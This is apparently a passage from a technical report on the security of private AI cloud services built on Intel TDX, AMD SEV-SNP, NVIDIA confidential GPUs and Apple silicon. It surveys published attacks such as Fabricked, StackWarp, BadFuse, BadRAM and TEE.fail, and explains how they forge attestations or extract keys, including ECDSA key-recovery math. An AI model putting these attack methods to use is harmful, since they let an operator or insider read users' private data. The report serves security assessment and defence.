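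The researchers modified the UEFI to skip that step, and SEV-SNP started anyway because the Secure Processor's firmware didn't check the lock. They also found that the device rules take priority when the Secure Processor writes to main memory. They added a device rule that covered the Reverse Map Table, so the Secure Processor's writes to the table went to an address with no device behind it. The setup appeared to succeed, but the table still had the contents the hypervisor had put there.

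From then on, they could change the table whenever they liked. In one demonstration, they switched on debug mode in a CVM that had already passed attestation. A single encrypted bit controls this mode. The researchers couldn't encrypt a value of their choice, but each time they overwrote the encrypted block, the bit had a 50% chance of flipping. Over 1,006 trials, they needed an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. The host could then have the Secure Processor decrypt the CVM's memory. In Meta's system, the phone checks that debug mode is off before sending a message, but an attacker could switch it on afterwards.

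In another demonstration, they started a modified CVM and replaced its recorded measurement with one from a genuine image. The Secure Processor then signed a report for the genuine image. The attack worked every time, and a phone would be unable to tell that the report was false.

Schlüter and colleagues tested only a Turin server because they had no suitable motherboard for the older generations. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes the flaw as affecting some Zen 5 products but also lists fixes for Milan and Genoa.

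Related attacks soon followed. *BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) makes the Secure Processor write to other components inside the chip, which lets an attacker disable the check that keeps devices out of a CVM's memory. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* traces both Fabricked and BreakFAST to untrusted software's ability to reconfigure connections that the trusted components depend on. In May, AMD (2026) disclosed another missing lock, CVE-2025-61972, that might let an administrator run code on the Secure Processor.

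The Staleus attack makes the Secure Processor work with outdated data. The hypervisor turns off cache coherency, the mechanism that keeps the Secure Processor's view of memory consistent with that of the main cores. According to *Staleus* (2026), the attacker can then read and write anywhere in a fully attested CVM. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes only a possible loss of integrity and notes that the attack requires precise timing.

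The newest attacks, Mior and Skyfall, became public in the week of 13 November 2026. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that both let a malicious host read data in a CVM, and that Mior also lets it change the data and fake the attestation. AMD dates its first fixes to 12 August. It planned to send server makers the full platform firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December, so many servers may not have it yet.

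All of these attacks matter for Meta's CVMs and for the AMD servers in Google's service. NCC Group concluded that a rogue Google administrator couldn't read private data, even with control of the hypervisor, but this is true only if SEV-SNP is secure. An administrator with a forged attestation might get Borg Prime to issue a token for a modified front end.

Fabricked and Mior are harder for a lone insider because they require control of the startup firmware. Google's production machines check the signature on that firmware, so an administrator would first have to bypass Titan. The check wouldn't stop Google itself, which decides what firmware its machines accept.

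### What a host can learn from encrypted memory

A host can also learn about a CVM's data without decrypting anything. *SNPeek*, a paper from Google and the German research centre CISPA, lists what the host can observe. By controlling the page tables, the host can follow which 4-kilobyte pages a CVM uses, and it can use the processor's cache to narrow this down to 64-byte blocks. On many AMD processors, the host can also read the encrypted memory to see which 16-byte blocks have changed, and use performance counters to see how many instructions and branches the CVM has executed.

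The encrypted blocks leak information because AMD's encryption is deterministic. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so the host can tell when memory returns to an earlier value. Researchers call this the ciphertext side channel. Schlüter and colleagues cite two attacks, HyperTheft and CipherSteal, that used it to recover neural networks' weights and users' inputs.

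AMD includes the memory address in the encryption so that identical data produces different ciphertext at different addresses. Heracles and Relocate+Vote, both published in 2025, get around this with an SEV-SNP command that moves a CVM's pages. Heracles is a chosen-plaintext attack, in which the attacker can have data of their choosing encrypted and compare the result with the victim's ciphertext.

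Even a simple program can leak information about its users. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a CVM that counts visits to websites. The attacker submits the same harmless address many times, then lets one real user's entry through. The program accesses memory differently depending on whether that entry is the same address or a new one, so the attacker learns something about the user. The attacker can prepare by running the CVM's code on their own machine and recording its behaviour. Private AI clouds publish their software for inspection, which makes this preparation easier, but if they kept it secret, outsiders would lose their main way of checking it.

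The code can leak too. *Lost in the Pages* (2025) describes how a malicious hypervisor can use an SEV-SNP guest's memory accesses to recover programs in WebAssembly, a portable form of compiled code.

AMD considers most of this outside SEV-SNP's threat model. It restated that position in *TDXRay*, its response to a paper on Intel processors, and classed all the paper's techniques as known, documented and out of scope. AMD recommends constant-time programming, writing code whose timing and memory accesses don't depend on secret data. That is difficult for a large program that handles text, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it isn't enough against the ciphertext side channel.

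Newer processors close some of these channels. AMD has added ciphertext hiding, which prevents the host from seeing even the encrypted memory. Asad and colleagues explain that a CVM can require this feature, but the leak remains on older chips and wherever the feature is off. AMD has also added protection for performance counters and a secure clock that the host can't adjust. The clock may help a CVM detect unusually frequent interruptions. The host can still observe page and cache activity.

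For Meta and Google, the risk depends partly on how recent their AMD processors are and whether the companies have turned these features on. Their models run on GPUs or TPUs, but the AMD processors handle readable text on its way to and from those chips. An attacker could learn something about a message's contents this way, but may not recover the whole message.

### A hidden setting that moves the stack

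In January 2026, CISPA researchers disclosed StackWarp, an attack that exploits an undocumented processor setting. Many processors run two threads on each core. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) found in *StackWarp* that a host on one thread could corrupt the stack pointer of a CVM on the other. The stack is an area of memory where a program keeps temporary values and the addresses it will return to, and the stack pointer marks the current position in it. Moving the pointer can make a program use the wrong data or jump to the wrong code.

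SecurityWeek reported that the researchers reconstructed an RSA-2048 private key, bypassed a password check for remote logins and ran code in the CVM's kernel. According to CISPA's announcement of *StackWarp* (Theobald, 2026), they did not need to read the CVM's unencrypted memory. SecurityWeek considered an attack outside the laboratory unlikely, but named rogue employees of a cloud provider among those who could carry one out.

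CISPA says the flaw affects Zen 1 to Zen 5, but AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists the first two generations of EPYC as unaffected. The disagreement matters little to Meta or Google because SEV-SNP began with Zen 3.

AMD's severity scores for StackWarp and Fabricked are too low for a private AI cloud. AMD gave StackWarp 3.2 out of 10 on one version of the standard scale and 4.6 on another, and it gave Fabricked 5.9. The scale lowers the score when an attack requires administrator rights. This makes sense for most software, but not for SEV-SNP, which exists to keep administrators out. AMD also scored Fabricked as causing no loss of confidentiality, even though the researchers could read a CVM's memory.

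### Malicious microcode

Every protection described so far assumes that the processor's instructions do what AMD intended. Microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out some of its instructions, can change what those instructions do. AMD updates microcode to fix flaws, and the processor is supposed to reject any update that AMD hasn't signed.

Google researchers reported EntrySign, a flaw that undermined this check. Shen and Qin attribute it to insecure cryptography in the update mechanism, which let an attacker load arbitrary microcode. Such microcode runs beneath a CVM and could defeat its isolation, however carefully Meta or Google wrote the software inside it. In its 2025 bulletin AMD-SB-3019, AMD rated the flaw's severity as high and warned that SEV could stop protecting a confidential guest.

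The fix required new microcode on every affected machine. Some machines also needed new SEV firmware, without which a remote user couldn't use attestation to tell a repaired machine from a vulnerable one.

### Intel TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode

Apple's servers on Google Cloud use Intel TDX, for which researchers have published fewer software attacks. The 2024 attack Heckler affected both TDX and SEV-SNP, according to SecurityWeek's *Confidential VMs Hacked via New Ahoi Attacks*. In this attack, the host sends a CVM unexpected interrupts, which are signals that make the processor pause a program and run other code. That code can change the program's data or execution path. A related attack, WeSee, used a special interrupt in SEV-SNP.

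*TDXRay* (May 2026) examined which signals a host can still observe despite TDX's isolation. Its tools run on the host and trace a CVM's memory accesses, in some cases down to a single cache line. TDX checks for hosts that interrupt a CVM after every instruction, which makes some spying harder, but it doesn't hide all access patterns. Apple's locked-down host is meant to keep administrators from running tools like these.

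The shorter list of TDX attacks is weak evidence that TDX is safer. Schlüter and colleagues also looked at Intel, but gave up because Intel's method of checking the internal network's configuration is proprietary and undocumented. They cite a review by Google, which found no weakness in how TDX handles a malicious UEFI but complained about missing specifications and source code.

Even less is known about NVIDIA's confidential mode, which Meta and Apple both use. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) concluded that the risks of extending TEEs to GPUs were still uncertain. GPUs have historically had weaker memory isolation than CPUs, and researchers often have to reverse-engineer NVIDIA's GPUs because the company keeps much of their design and driver software private.

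A flaw in the CPU's TEE can also expose GPU data. The GPU's driver and session keys are inside the CVM, so an attacker who can read the CVM's memory could obtain the keys or copy the text before the driver encrypts it. A successful attack on SEV-SNP would therefore largely defeat NVIDIA's encryption of the CPU-GPU connection in Meta's service, and a break of TDX could do the same on Apple's Google Cloud servers.

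### How a fix reaches the phone

A fix protects users only after the chipmaker releases new firmware or microcode, the operator installs it, and the verifier starts refusing machines with older versions. If the verifier still accepts an older version, a malicious administrator can leave it in place or reinstall it.

AMD's bulletins list several of the software flaws described above, with the dates on which it released fixes to server makers.

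| Attack | Identifier | AMD generations with fixes | Public | First fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | CVE-2025-0033 | Zen 3, 4 and 5 | October 2025 | By October 2025 |
| StackWarp | CVE-2025-29943 | Zen 3, 4 and 5 | January 2026 | June 2025 |
| Fabricked | CVE-2025-54510 | Zen 3, 4 and 5 | April 2026 | November 2025 |
| Staleus | CVE-2025-54509 | Zen 4 and 5 | June 2026 | November 2025 |

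For some flaws, AMD also publishes the lowest version that a verifier should accept. On a standard Turin processor, the SEV firmware must be at least version 5 to rule out Fabricked, and the microcode must be at least version 81 to rule out StackWarp. A verifier that checked only one of these numbers would not rule out the other attack. AMD added the StackWarp numbers on 27 February 2026, six weeks after publishing the bulletin.

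In Meta's service, users' phones enforce the minimum firmware versions themselves. Since the fix for a flaw that Trail of Bits found, compromised firmware can't simply report a newer version. In Google's service, Borg Prime checks the AMD servers, so users depend on Google to raise the minimum. Apple's verifier has to make an equivalent check on the component versions in Intel's report.

Raising the minimum version too early would cut off servers that the operator hasn't updated, so verifiers may keep accepting a vulnerable version for a while. Disclosure is also difficult. Schlüter and colleagues point out that cloud providers have to learn about a flaw before their customers do, even though the provider may be the attacker in this threat model. They told only AMD, which they left to coordinate with everyone else.

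Shen and Qin explain how an AMD chip ties its attestation key, the VCEK, to the firmware version. Each updatable component has a version number from 0 to 255. The chip starts with a secret root seed and hashes it once for every step from 255 down to the installed version. The value for version 4 is therefore the seed hashed 251 times. Someone who has it can hash it once more to get the value for version 3, but someone with only the version 3 value can't reverse the hash to get the one for version 4. A final hash separates the key material from this chain.

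If a verifier doesn't enforce a minimum firmware version, an attacker can exploit an old flaw in AMD's Milan chips. With early firmware, the chip checked AMD's signature on the encrypted file but didn't check the decrypted result. Shen and Qin's attack, MilanLaunchy, supplies the wrong decryption key to turn a properly signed file into code that jumps to the attacker's own program. Finding a suitable key took a few minutes on average.

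AMD dealt with the flaw, CVE-2021-26315, in 2021 by no longer distributing encrypted firmware and by raising the version number. But the faulty check is in the chip's read-only code, which still accepts the old firmware. An administrator can reinstall that firmware, take over the Secure Processor and obtain the key for the old version. AMD certifies this key as genuine. Unless a verifier requires the newer version, it would accept a report signed with this key, whatever software the report lists.

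Shen and Qin then broke the second defence with an attack they called BadFuse. On Milan, the Secure Processor's later software can't read the fuses that hold the root seed, but it can write to them. The researchers used this write access to recover the seed in two ways. One was to burn the fingerprint of their own signing key into the chip, which then accepted their firmware as version 255 and gave it a value equivalent to the root seed.

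The other was to change the seed one bit at a time. A fuse can go from 0 to 1 but not back. After setting each bit, they restarted the machine and checked whether the attestation key had changed. If the key had changed, the bit had been 0; otherwise it was already 1. Repeating this for all 256 bits revealed the original seed. With it, they could sign reports for any firmware version, including ones AMD hadn't released.

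AMD replied on 29 April 2026 that no action was necessary, because BadFuse depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits a previously disclosed flaw. This answer is unconvincing because the version-dependent keys were supposed to make old flaws harmless once a verifier required newer firmware, and BadFuse defeats that protection. Genoa and Turin check the decrypted firmware as well, so MilanLaunchy doesn't work on them.

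An attacker could run BadFuse on a Milan processor bought elsewhere, which makes Meta's unfinished allowlist of chips more important. A service could also protect itself by refusing all Milan processors.

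## What can a person with physical access do to commodity TEEs?

Someone who can attach a device to a running server's memory can steal secrets from both Intel's and AMD's TEEs, using equipment that costs less than $1,000. On Intel servers, those secrets include a key that lets the attacker forge attestations. Chipmakers could fix most of the software attacks with new firmware or microcode, but not this weakness, because it comes from how the processor encrypts its memory.

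### Why the same data always looks the same

Intel's server processors encrypt memory with a standard method called AES-XTS, and AMD's use a close relative, AES-XEX. Both work on blocks of 16 bytes. In simplified form, the processor turns a block of data P into the ciphertext C like this:

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

E is encryption with a secret key, ⊕ combines two values bit by bit, and T is a secret value that the processor calculates from the memory address. T differs between addresses but not between writes, so writing the same data to the same address again gives the same ciphertext until the key changes. This determinism is behind AMD's ciphertext side channel, and Intel's encryption has it too.

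Suppose a program stores the answer to a yes-or-no question at one address. It writes "no", and someone watching the wires between the processor and the memory module sees the ciphertext 7A41 (a real block would be longer). Later, the program writes to the same address, and the observer sees 7A41 again. The observer can't decrypt 7A41, but if they know the first answer was "no", they know the second was too. An attacker who can get the program to write many known values can build a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to values for that address.

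If the second write was "yes", an attacker who can also change the memory can put 7A41 back, and the processor will decrypt it to a valid "no". To detect this, the processor would need to check freshness, meaning that the data is the latest version it wrote. An integrity check alone would miss the change, because it only detects data that the processor never wrote at that address.

Intel (2026) acknowledges these limits in a technical paper on its memory protections. The encryption keeps data confidential from a physical attacker who sees the ciphertext only once, for example by taking a memory module after a shutdown, but not reliably from one who watches the ciphertext change. Intel also lists no protection against physical replay, in which an attacker puts old data back.

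Intel's original SGX, on PC processors, had stronger memory encryption than Intel's servers that run CVMs have now. It used a counter, so repeated data didn't produce repeated ciphertext, and it checked both integrity and freshness. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel gave this up to increase the memory it could encrypt from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. The trade was understandable, since 512 megabytes is far too little for a server that runs CVMs.

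### BadRAM and Battering RAM

In the BadRAM attack of 2024, researchers made a memory module appear larger to the processor than it was, SecurityWeek reported. Startup firmware reads each module's size and speed from a small configuration chip on the module. Given the false size, the processor used addresses that had no memory of their own, and the module sent each of them to a location that already had another address. Two addresses for the same location are called aliases.

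Aliases undermine AMD's Reverse Map Table, which records the owner of each page by its address. The table can correctly list the host as the owner of one address and a CVM as the owner of another, even though both addresses lead to the same physical memory. The host can then overwrite the CVM's encrypted data or restore an old copy without violating the table's ownership rules.

*BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke et al., 2025) used this to defeat SEV-SNP's attestation. The researchers recorded the encrypted measurement of a genuine CVM, then restored it after starting an altered one, so the Secure Processor signed a report for the genuine software. The equipment cost about $10, and the attacker needed access to the module only once.

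Some attackers might not need physical access. Security Boulevard's *AMD Chip VM Memory Protections Broken by BadRAM* (2024) explains that some manufacturers leave the configuration chip on their memory modules unlocked, for instance so that gamers can control the modules' lights. An administrator could make the change to such a module from software. Compromised startup firmware could also create the aliases.

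Intel's TDX and current SGX already checked for memory aliases at startup before BadRAM. AMD added a similar check afterward, and Asad and colleagues note that its attestation reports now show whether the check finished. A verifier can therefore refuse a machine that did not complete it.

In 2025 some of the same researchers got around these startup checks with Battering RAM. They built an interposer for DDR4, the older of the two memory types common in servers. The interposer passes signals through normally during startup, when the firmware looks for aliases, and creates aliases only once the machine is running. It worked against both Intel's and AMD's defences.

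KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, says the attack costs less than 50 euros and requires only limited physical access to the motherboard. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update can fix the problem. Both chipmakers replied that physical attacks are outside their threat models. Intel also said that a memory-encryption feature on some Xeon processors can offer extra protection.

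Battering RAM is a serious threat to older servers, but the published device doesn't fit newer ones that use DDR5. AMD's Milan processors use DDR4, while Genoa and Turin use DDR5. Meta and Google could therefore avoid both this attack and BadFuse by excluding Milan.

### WireTap

Unlike Battering RAM, which interferes with memory operations, WireTap only copies the encrypted memory traffic on a DDR4 server, using an interposer. The attacker then searches the copy for repeated ciphertext. The attack targeted SGX, which TDX attestation also depends on.

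*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, summarises the WireTap attack. With less than $1,000 of equipment and in under 45 minutes, the WireTap researchers recovered a signing key and used it to forge SGX attestations, which Intel's verification library accepted. They then joined a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep its data private, and received a secret that its servers share.

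Some blockchain networks let anyone run a server, so an attacker may own the machine and can work on it undisturbed. WireTap recommended that such networks stop trusting every newcomer that presents a valid attestation. Private AI clouds don't admit strangers' servers on purpose, but a phone that accepts any genuine chip can be fooled by a server the attacker owns.

### TEE.fail

TEE.fail, made public on 28 October 2025, extended WireTap's method to DDR5 and therefore to current servers. Earlier research had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, built theirs for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, including an outdated instrument for recording electrical signals. They tested it on fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 are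 also affected.

The interposer could watch only one memory channel, but an Intel server needs at least eight memory modules to use TDX, which gives it 16 channels. The researchers changed the host's operating system so that the data they wanted would pass through the channel they were watching. They also controlled the protected program's progress so that they could tell which ciphertext belonged to which step. The attack therefore required administrator control of the host as well as physical access.

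An SGX program signs TDX attestations with an attestation key. A second SGX program, the Provisioning Certification Enclave, vouches for that key using its Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which Intel certifies for each machine. An attacker who steals the PCK can therefore vouch for an attestation key of their own.

The PCK signs with a standard method called ECDSA. Each signature uses a new secret number k and consists of two public values, r and s:

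s = (h + r·d) / k (mod n)

Here h is the hash of the signed message, d is the private key and n is a public constant. Everything except k and d is public, so someone who learns k for a single signature can calculate the private key:

d = (s·k − h) / r (mod n)

The signing program processes k in small pieces and uses each piece to choose a value from a table. Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary of the ciphertexts for those values. They then watched one signing operation, matched its ciphertexts with the dictionary and recovered k piece by piece. The repeated ciphertexts revealed k, so the attack didn't need any information from the program's timing.

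**Forging attestations.** The researchers extracted the PCK from a machine that Intel's system rated "UpToDate", its highest level of trust. With that key, they could sign a report for any software on any computer, even one with no TEE. The Ritual engineer's essay reports that one forged TDX attestation passed verification despite containing nonsensical measurements, and that the attack takes about 15 minutes.

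Replacing Intel's attestation system wouldn't solve the whole problem. In another demonstration, Chuang and colleagues took a private key directly from Secret Network's SGX program, without extracting the PCK, and could then obtain the network's master key. Any program that uses a secret key in memory could leak it in a similar way, although the attacker has to understand how that program works.

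AMD's ciphertext hiding works against software on the host, but it can't hide the signals on the memory bus. Chuang and colleagues used the interposer to extract ECDSA signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, running in a CVM on a Zen 5 processor with this protection. The OpenSSL code was constant-time, as AMD recommends.

This result is less severe than the one for Intel because the stolen keys belonged to software in the CVM, and the researchers don't report extracting the VCEK, AMD's attestation key. An attacker with a CVM's key can impersonate that CVM for as long as others accept the key, but can't sign attestation reports for arbitrary software.

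**Borrowing a GPU's attestation.** The researchers also defeated NVIDIA's Confidential Computing without attacking the GPU. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses from Nvidia, AMD, and Intel* explains that an NVIDIA attestation isn't tied to the virtual machine that uses the GPU. A virtual machine can therefore present a genuine report from one GPU while using another GPU, or none.

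Trusted software in the CVM normally checks the GPU it is connected to. Chuang and colleagues replaced that software, forged the Intel attestation that should have exposed the change, and presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer. They did this with dstack, a toolkit for running programs in TDX. A language model chat program then appeared to run in both an Intel and an NVIDIA TEE when it was running in neither. Both signatures on the GPU's side were genuine, and only the CPU's evidence was forged.

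### What this means for the three services

Apple's servers on Google Cloud are the most directly exposed to the forgery because they rely on TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's requirement of two independent roots of trust seems like a good choice, as long as the system ties both reports to the same machine. If Apple had accepted Intel and NVIDIA reports without tying them together, an attacker could have met the requirement with one forged report and one borrowed from another machine.

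The locked-down host should also help, because the TEE.fail attack required changing the host's operating system, and Apple's verifier should reject a host with unapproved software. Someone who can reach the motherboard might try to tamper with Titan's connections too, but that extra step would make the attack considerably harder than the laboratory version.

Apple's separate virtual machine for decryption keys offers less protection here, because it too keeps its data in memory that an interposer can watch.

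Meta's phones rely on AMD's signature, so the PCK theft doesn't affect them. Extracting keys from an AMD CVM does, but Meta creates a new TLS key for each connection and ties it to a random number from the phone. An attacker who recovered that key after the connection ended couldn't use it to start another. A longer-lived secret in the CVM would be more useful to an attacker.

A forged AMD measurement, like the one in BadRAM, would be worse for Meta, because an attacker who could start an altered predictor with the genuine predictor's measurement could remove its check of the GPU.

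If an attacker could use an interposer to recover the private key of one of Google's AMD servers, they could impersonate that server until its token from Borg Prime expired. The harm would depend on how long the tokens last.

None of these researchers attacked Apple's, Meta's or Google's production servers or showed that an interposer can read an ordinary conversation word by word. Repeated ciphertext reveals most when the attacker can predict the possible values, as with pieces of a key. Free text is harder to recover, although an attacker with the right decryption key wouldn't need to recover it from memory.

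### Out of scope for the chipmakers

In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel says it still considers such attacks out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also indicated that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption on current processors.

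In an earlier white paper, Intel described TDX more generously, saying that it can help protect data from "many hardware-based attacks" and lets customers remove the cloud platform's operators from the trusted computing base. Both statements can be true if TDX blocks only simple hardware attacks and the operators don't physically tamper with the machines, but a customer could easily take them to promise broader protection.

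Asad and colleagues defend the chipmakers' position, arguing that attacks like TEE.fail confirm AMD was right to leave physical security to the company that houses the machine. This position is consistent as a specification, and it works for a bank that rents servers and mainly fears a hacker who takes over the hypervisor.

Trusting the people who have physical access to the hardware works less well when the service's main promise is that the company running it can't read the data. Meta's threat model treats insiders with physical access as possible attackers, but AMD assumes they are honest. Google tells users that even Google can't access their data, but relies on its own data-centre security to protect against most hardware attacks. Apple's highest level for private AI services requires resistance to compromised hardware, and Apple now runs part of its service on machines that Google's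 staff can open.

Chipmakers rely on whoever houses the server, but their attestations don't identify that party. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* calls this the "physical-access gap". Flashbots is a research group that uses TDX for its own blockchain services.

Intel has proposed Platform Ownership Endorsement to provide the missing information. A cloud provider would sign a statement that a particular machine belongs to it, and a verifier would compare the machine's identifier with the one in the attestation. A provider that sold the machine could cancel the endorsement by resetting the identifier. When the Ritual engineer wrote the essay, Intel hadn't yet released the tools, and AMD had announced no equivalent.

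An endorsement, like Apple's hardware ledger or the allowlist that reviewers recommended to Meta, would stop an attacker from using a processor bought elsewhere, but an insider who took the key from a listed machine could still forge attestations. These would carry an approved identifier until someone noticed the theft.

### How realistic is an attack in a data centre?

The best argument against worrying too much about these attacks is that they require physical access to the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* calls them "loud". Someone has to bring equipment past guards and access controls, install it in a live server and get the data out. That involves several people who might leave traces or report it. The essay also says that the attack is cheap and fast once someone has access, even briefly through an insider.

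The guards are a real obstacle to an outsider. A dishonest technician is already inside, but would also need control of the host's software, and cloud companies can give that control to other employees. A technician working with one of those employees would be more dangerous than either alone.

Physical security can't protect users from the company itself, which employs the guards, technicians and administrators. The company could take a server to a laboratory and let its own engineers work on it for weeks.

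Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware transparency for confidential computing at Google before joining Apple in 2025, doubts that the technology should try to exclude the host completely. Glaze, quoted in the essay, says the technology's purpose is to make "compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". Glaze adds that no sensible company would order its staff to steal from customers, since one whistleblower could destroy the business.

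This reasonably explains why Apple, Meta or Google probably wouldn't attack their own users. But it relies on the company's reputation and incentives, and private AI clouds are supposed to make those matter less. It also applies less to a secret government order, because the company can't publicize its resistance and staff may face legal penalties for disclosing the order. The cost of equipment is also unlikely to stop a government.

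An interposer on one server exposes only the requests that reach that server, and the services' anonymous routing should keep the attacker from choosing whose requests those are. A stolen attestation key is more useful because the attacker could use it to impersonate an approved server repeatedly, from other hardware, until the verifier rejects the key. Stealing the key could take only a few minutes with one machine.

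### Which protections would close the gap?

Integrity and freshness checks would let a processor detect a device that alters memory or restores old data. The encryption would also have to produce different ciphertext each time it encrypts the same data to defeat a device that only reads memory traffic. The table combines the comparison by De Meulemeester and colleagues with Intel's description of its two modes where the two sources differ on TDX.

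| Design | Detects altered memory | Detects old data put back |
|---|---|---|
| Original SGX, on PCs | Yes | Yes |
| Intel TDX and current SGX, logical integrity mode | No | No |
| Intel TDX and current SGX, cryptographic integrity mode | Partly | No |
| AMD SEV-SNP | No | No |
| Arm CCA | No | No |

De Meulemeester and colleagues credit TDX with integrity protection, as Cheng and colleagues did when describing how Intel processors detect tampering. Intel shows that this protection applies against physical attackers only in the cryptographic mode, in which the processor stores a 28-bit check value with each 64 bytes of memory. A random change would have about a 1 in 268 million chance of passing the check.

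Intel offers this mode on fifth-generation Xeon processors and some Xeon 6 models. It should make attacks like Battering RAM harder, but it wouldn't stop TEE.fail, because that attack's interposer only reads the data and the encryption is still deterministic. The check values also take up space that the memory normally uses to correct errors, so turning the mode on sacrifices some reliability. It isn't clear which mode Apple's Google Cloud servers use.

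Software can reduce the leak by mixing new random data into a sensitive value each time it writes it. Intel warns that adding randomness only once just makes the attacker's dictionary larger. Fresh randomness on every write takes extra storage, and applying it to everything a language model processes would be impractical, but it makes more sense for a few important keys.

The proposal *SecDDR* (2022) would protect the connection between the processor and memory. The memory module would contain a secret key and prove its identity to the processor at startup. The two would then authenticate their traffic and keep matching counters, so that a device between them couldn't replay an old message unnoticed. The design would need new memory modules, and users would also have to trust the memory's maker.

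Putting the memory inside the processor's package would remove the exposed connection that these interposers use. De Meulemeester and colleagues list this and stronger cryptography as the two principled remedies, but note that memory in the package is limited in size and can't be expanded. The H100s in Meta's service already have such memory, but it doesn't protect the same text while it passes through the AMD server's ordinary memory modules.

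Of the processors compared here, only the original SGX on PCs protected both the integrity and the freshness of memory, and Intel has since dropped it from PCs. Arm's CCA wouldn't restore those protections, and Flashbots notes that no chip with CCA was on sale yet. Chuang and colleagues expect attacks on the memory bus to remain possible for the foreseeable future. In their responses to TEE.fail, neither AMD nor Intel promised a processor that would prevent such attacks.

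## Are Apple's chips and Google's TPUs safer, or only less studied?

No published attack has done to Apple silicon or Google's data-centre TPUs what TEE.fail did to Intel and AMD processors. This is partly because Apple's design lacks some of what those attacks needed. Hardly anyone outside Google has been able to try such an attack on its TPUs.

### Would the memory attacks work?

The TEE.fail interposer fits between a memory module and its motherboard slot (Schneier, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025). Macs with Apple's M-series chips have no such slot, because Apple puts the memory in the same package as the processor. The CPU and GPU share this "unified memory", but nothing outside the chip can, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Apple silicon* (2024). An attacker would have to open the package or tap connections much smaller than those on a motherboard.

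PCC nodes are probably built this way, since the whole M series is. Apple says in its launch post that the nodes use "custom Apple silicon" but doesn't describe their memory.

WireTap and TEE.fail also relied on deterministic encryption, and Apple may be more exposed on this point. Apple documents memory encryption for the Secure Enclave, but that description doesn't cover the memory where the main processor and GPU work on people's requests. If Apple leaves that memory unencrypted, an attacker who reached its connections could read the text directly, without a dictionary of repeated ciphertexts. Protection would depend entirely on how hard the package is to open.

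The Secure Enclave's own region of memory has stronger protection than Intel's or AMD's servers offer. Apple (2026) explains that the Secure Enclave creates a random memory key at each startup. Whenever it writes a block, a circuit called the Memory Protection Engine encrypts the block and calculates an authentication tag for it. On chips since the A11, the tag also depends on an anti-replay value that the circuit updates with every write. A tree of further values, rooted in memory inside the Secure Enclave, protects the anti-replay values. If a tag doesn't match, the Secure Enclave stops accepting requests until the machine restarts.

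An attacker therefore can't alter the Secure Enclave's memory or restore old data to it without being detected. Intel dropped these protections when it expanded SGX to protect more memory, but Apple can keep them because the Secure Enclave needs little memory.

One possible gap is that the Memory Protection Engine's encryption might be deterministic until the next restart, like the kind TEE.fail exploited. The engine uses AES-XEX, as AMD's processors do, and in Apple's description the anti-replay value changes the tag but not the encryption. A device that only read memory traffic wouldn't cause a tag mismatch, but an attacker would still have to get it inside the chip package and find useful traffic to read.

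It probably wouldn't find the attestation key. Keys derived from the Secure Enclave's UID stay in dedicated circuits, unlike Intel's certification key. Apple describes a node's certified keys as "rooted in" the UID, which suggests, but doesn't confirm, that they have this protection.

TPUs also have their high-bandwidth memory inside the package, so an interposer like the one in TEE.fail wouldn't fit. But a request reaches the TPU through the server's ordinary processor, whose memory may well be on modules. Google Cloud lists memory modules among the targets of a rogue employee, who could freeze one to preserve its contents and take it away to read. Google's remedy is to encrypt memory, which it describes for CPUs and GPUs without mentioning TPUs.

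Titan, a separate chip, holds the keys that attest a TPU server, so copying main memory traffic shouldn't reveal them. The keys for the server's encrypted connections may be easier to reach if they are in the host's memory.

### Attacks on Apple's hardware since 2019

Researchers and spies have broken parts of Apple's hardware several times, mostly on phones and laptops. In the table, A-series chips are from iPhones and iPads, M-series chips are mainly from Macs, and S-series chips are from watches.

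| Attack | Public | Chips | Access needed | On a PCC node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| checkm8 | September 2019 | Up to A11 | USB connection | Needs someone at the machine; chips almost certainly too old |
| Secure Enclave ROM flaw | August 2020 | A7 to A11 | Physical access during startup | Same |
| Operation Triangulation registers | December 2023 | A12 to A16 | Control of the kernel, gained through a message | Conceivable after a break-in, but Apple has blocked these registers |
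| GoFetch | March 2024 | M1 to M3 | A program on the machine | Only after a break-in |
| SLAP | January 2025 | M2, A15 and later | A web page in Safari | Only after a break-in |
| FLOP | January 2025 | M3, M4, A17 | A web page | Only after a break-in |
| usbliter8 | June 2026 | A12, A13, S4, S5 | USB connection and a microcontroller | Needs someone at the machine; chips almost certainly too old |
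| SLAC | August 2026 | M1 | A program on the machine | Only after a break-in |

Three of these attacks exploit flaws that Apple can't patch because they are in read-only startup code. With checkm8, someone who connects to a phone by USB can run their own code in the Boot ROM and make it skip the signature check on the next program.

Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019) notes that Apple's threat model for the Secure Enclave already included another Boot ROM exploit. For example, switching a phone into its debugging state makes the Secure Enclave change a key that the user's data depends on, so the existing data becomes unreadable.

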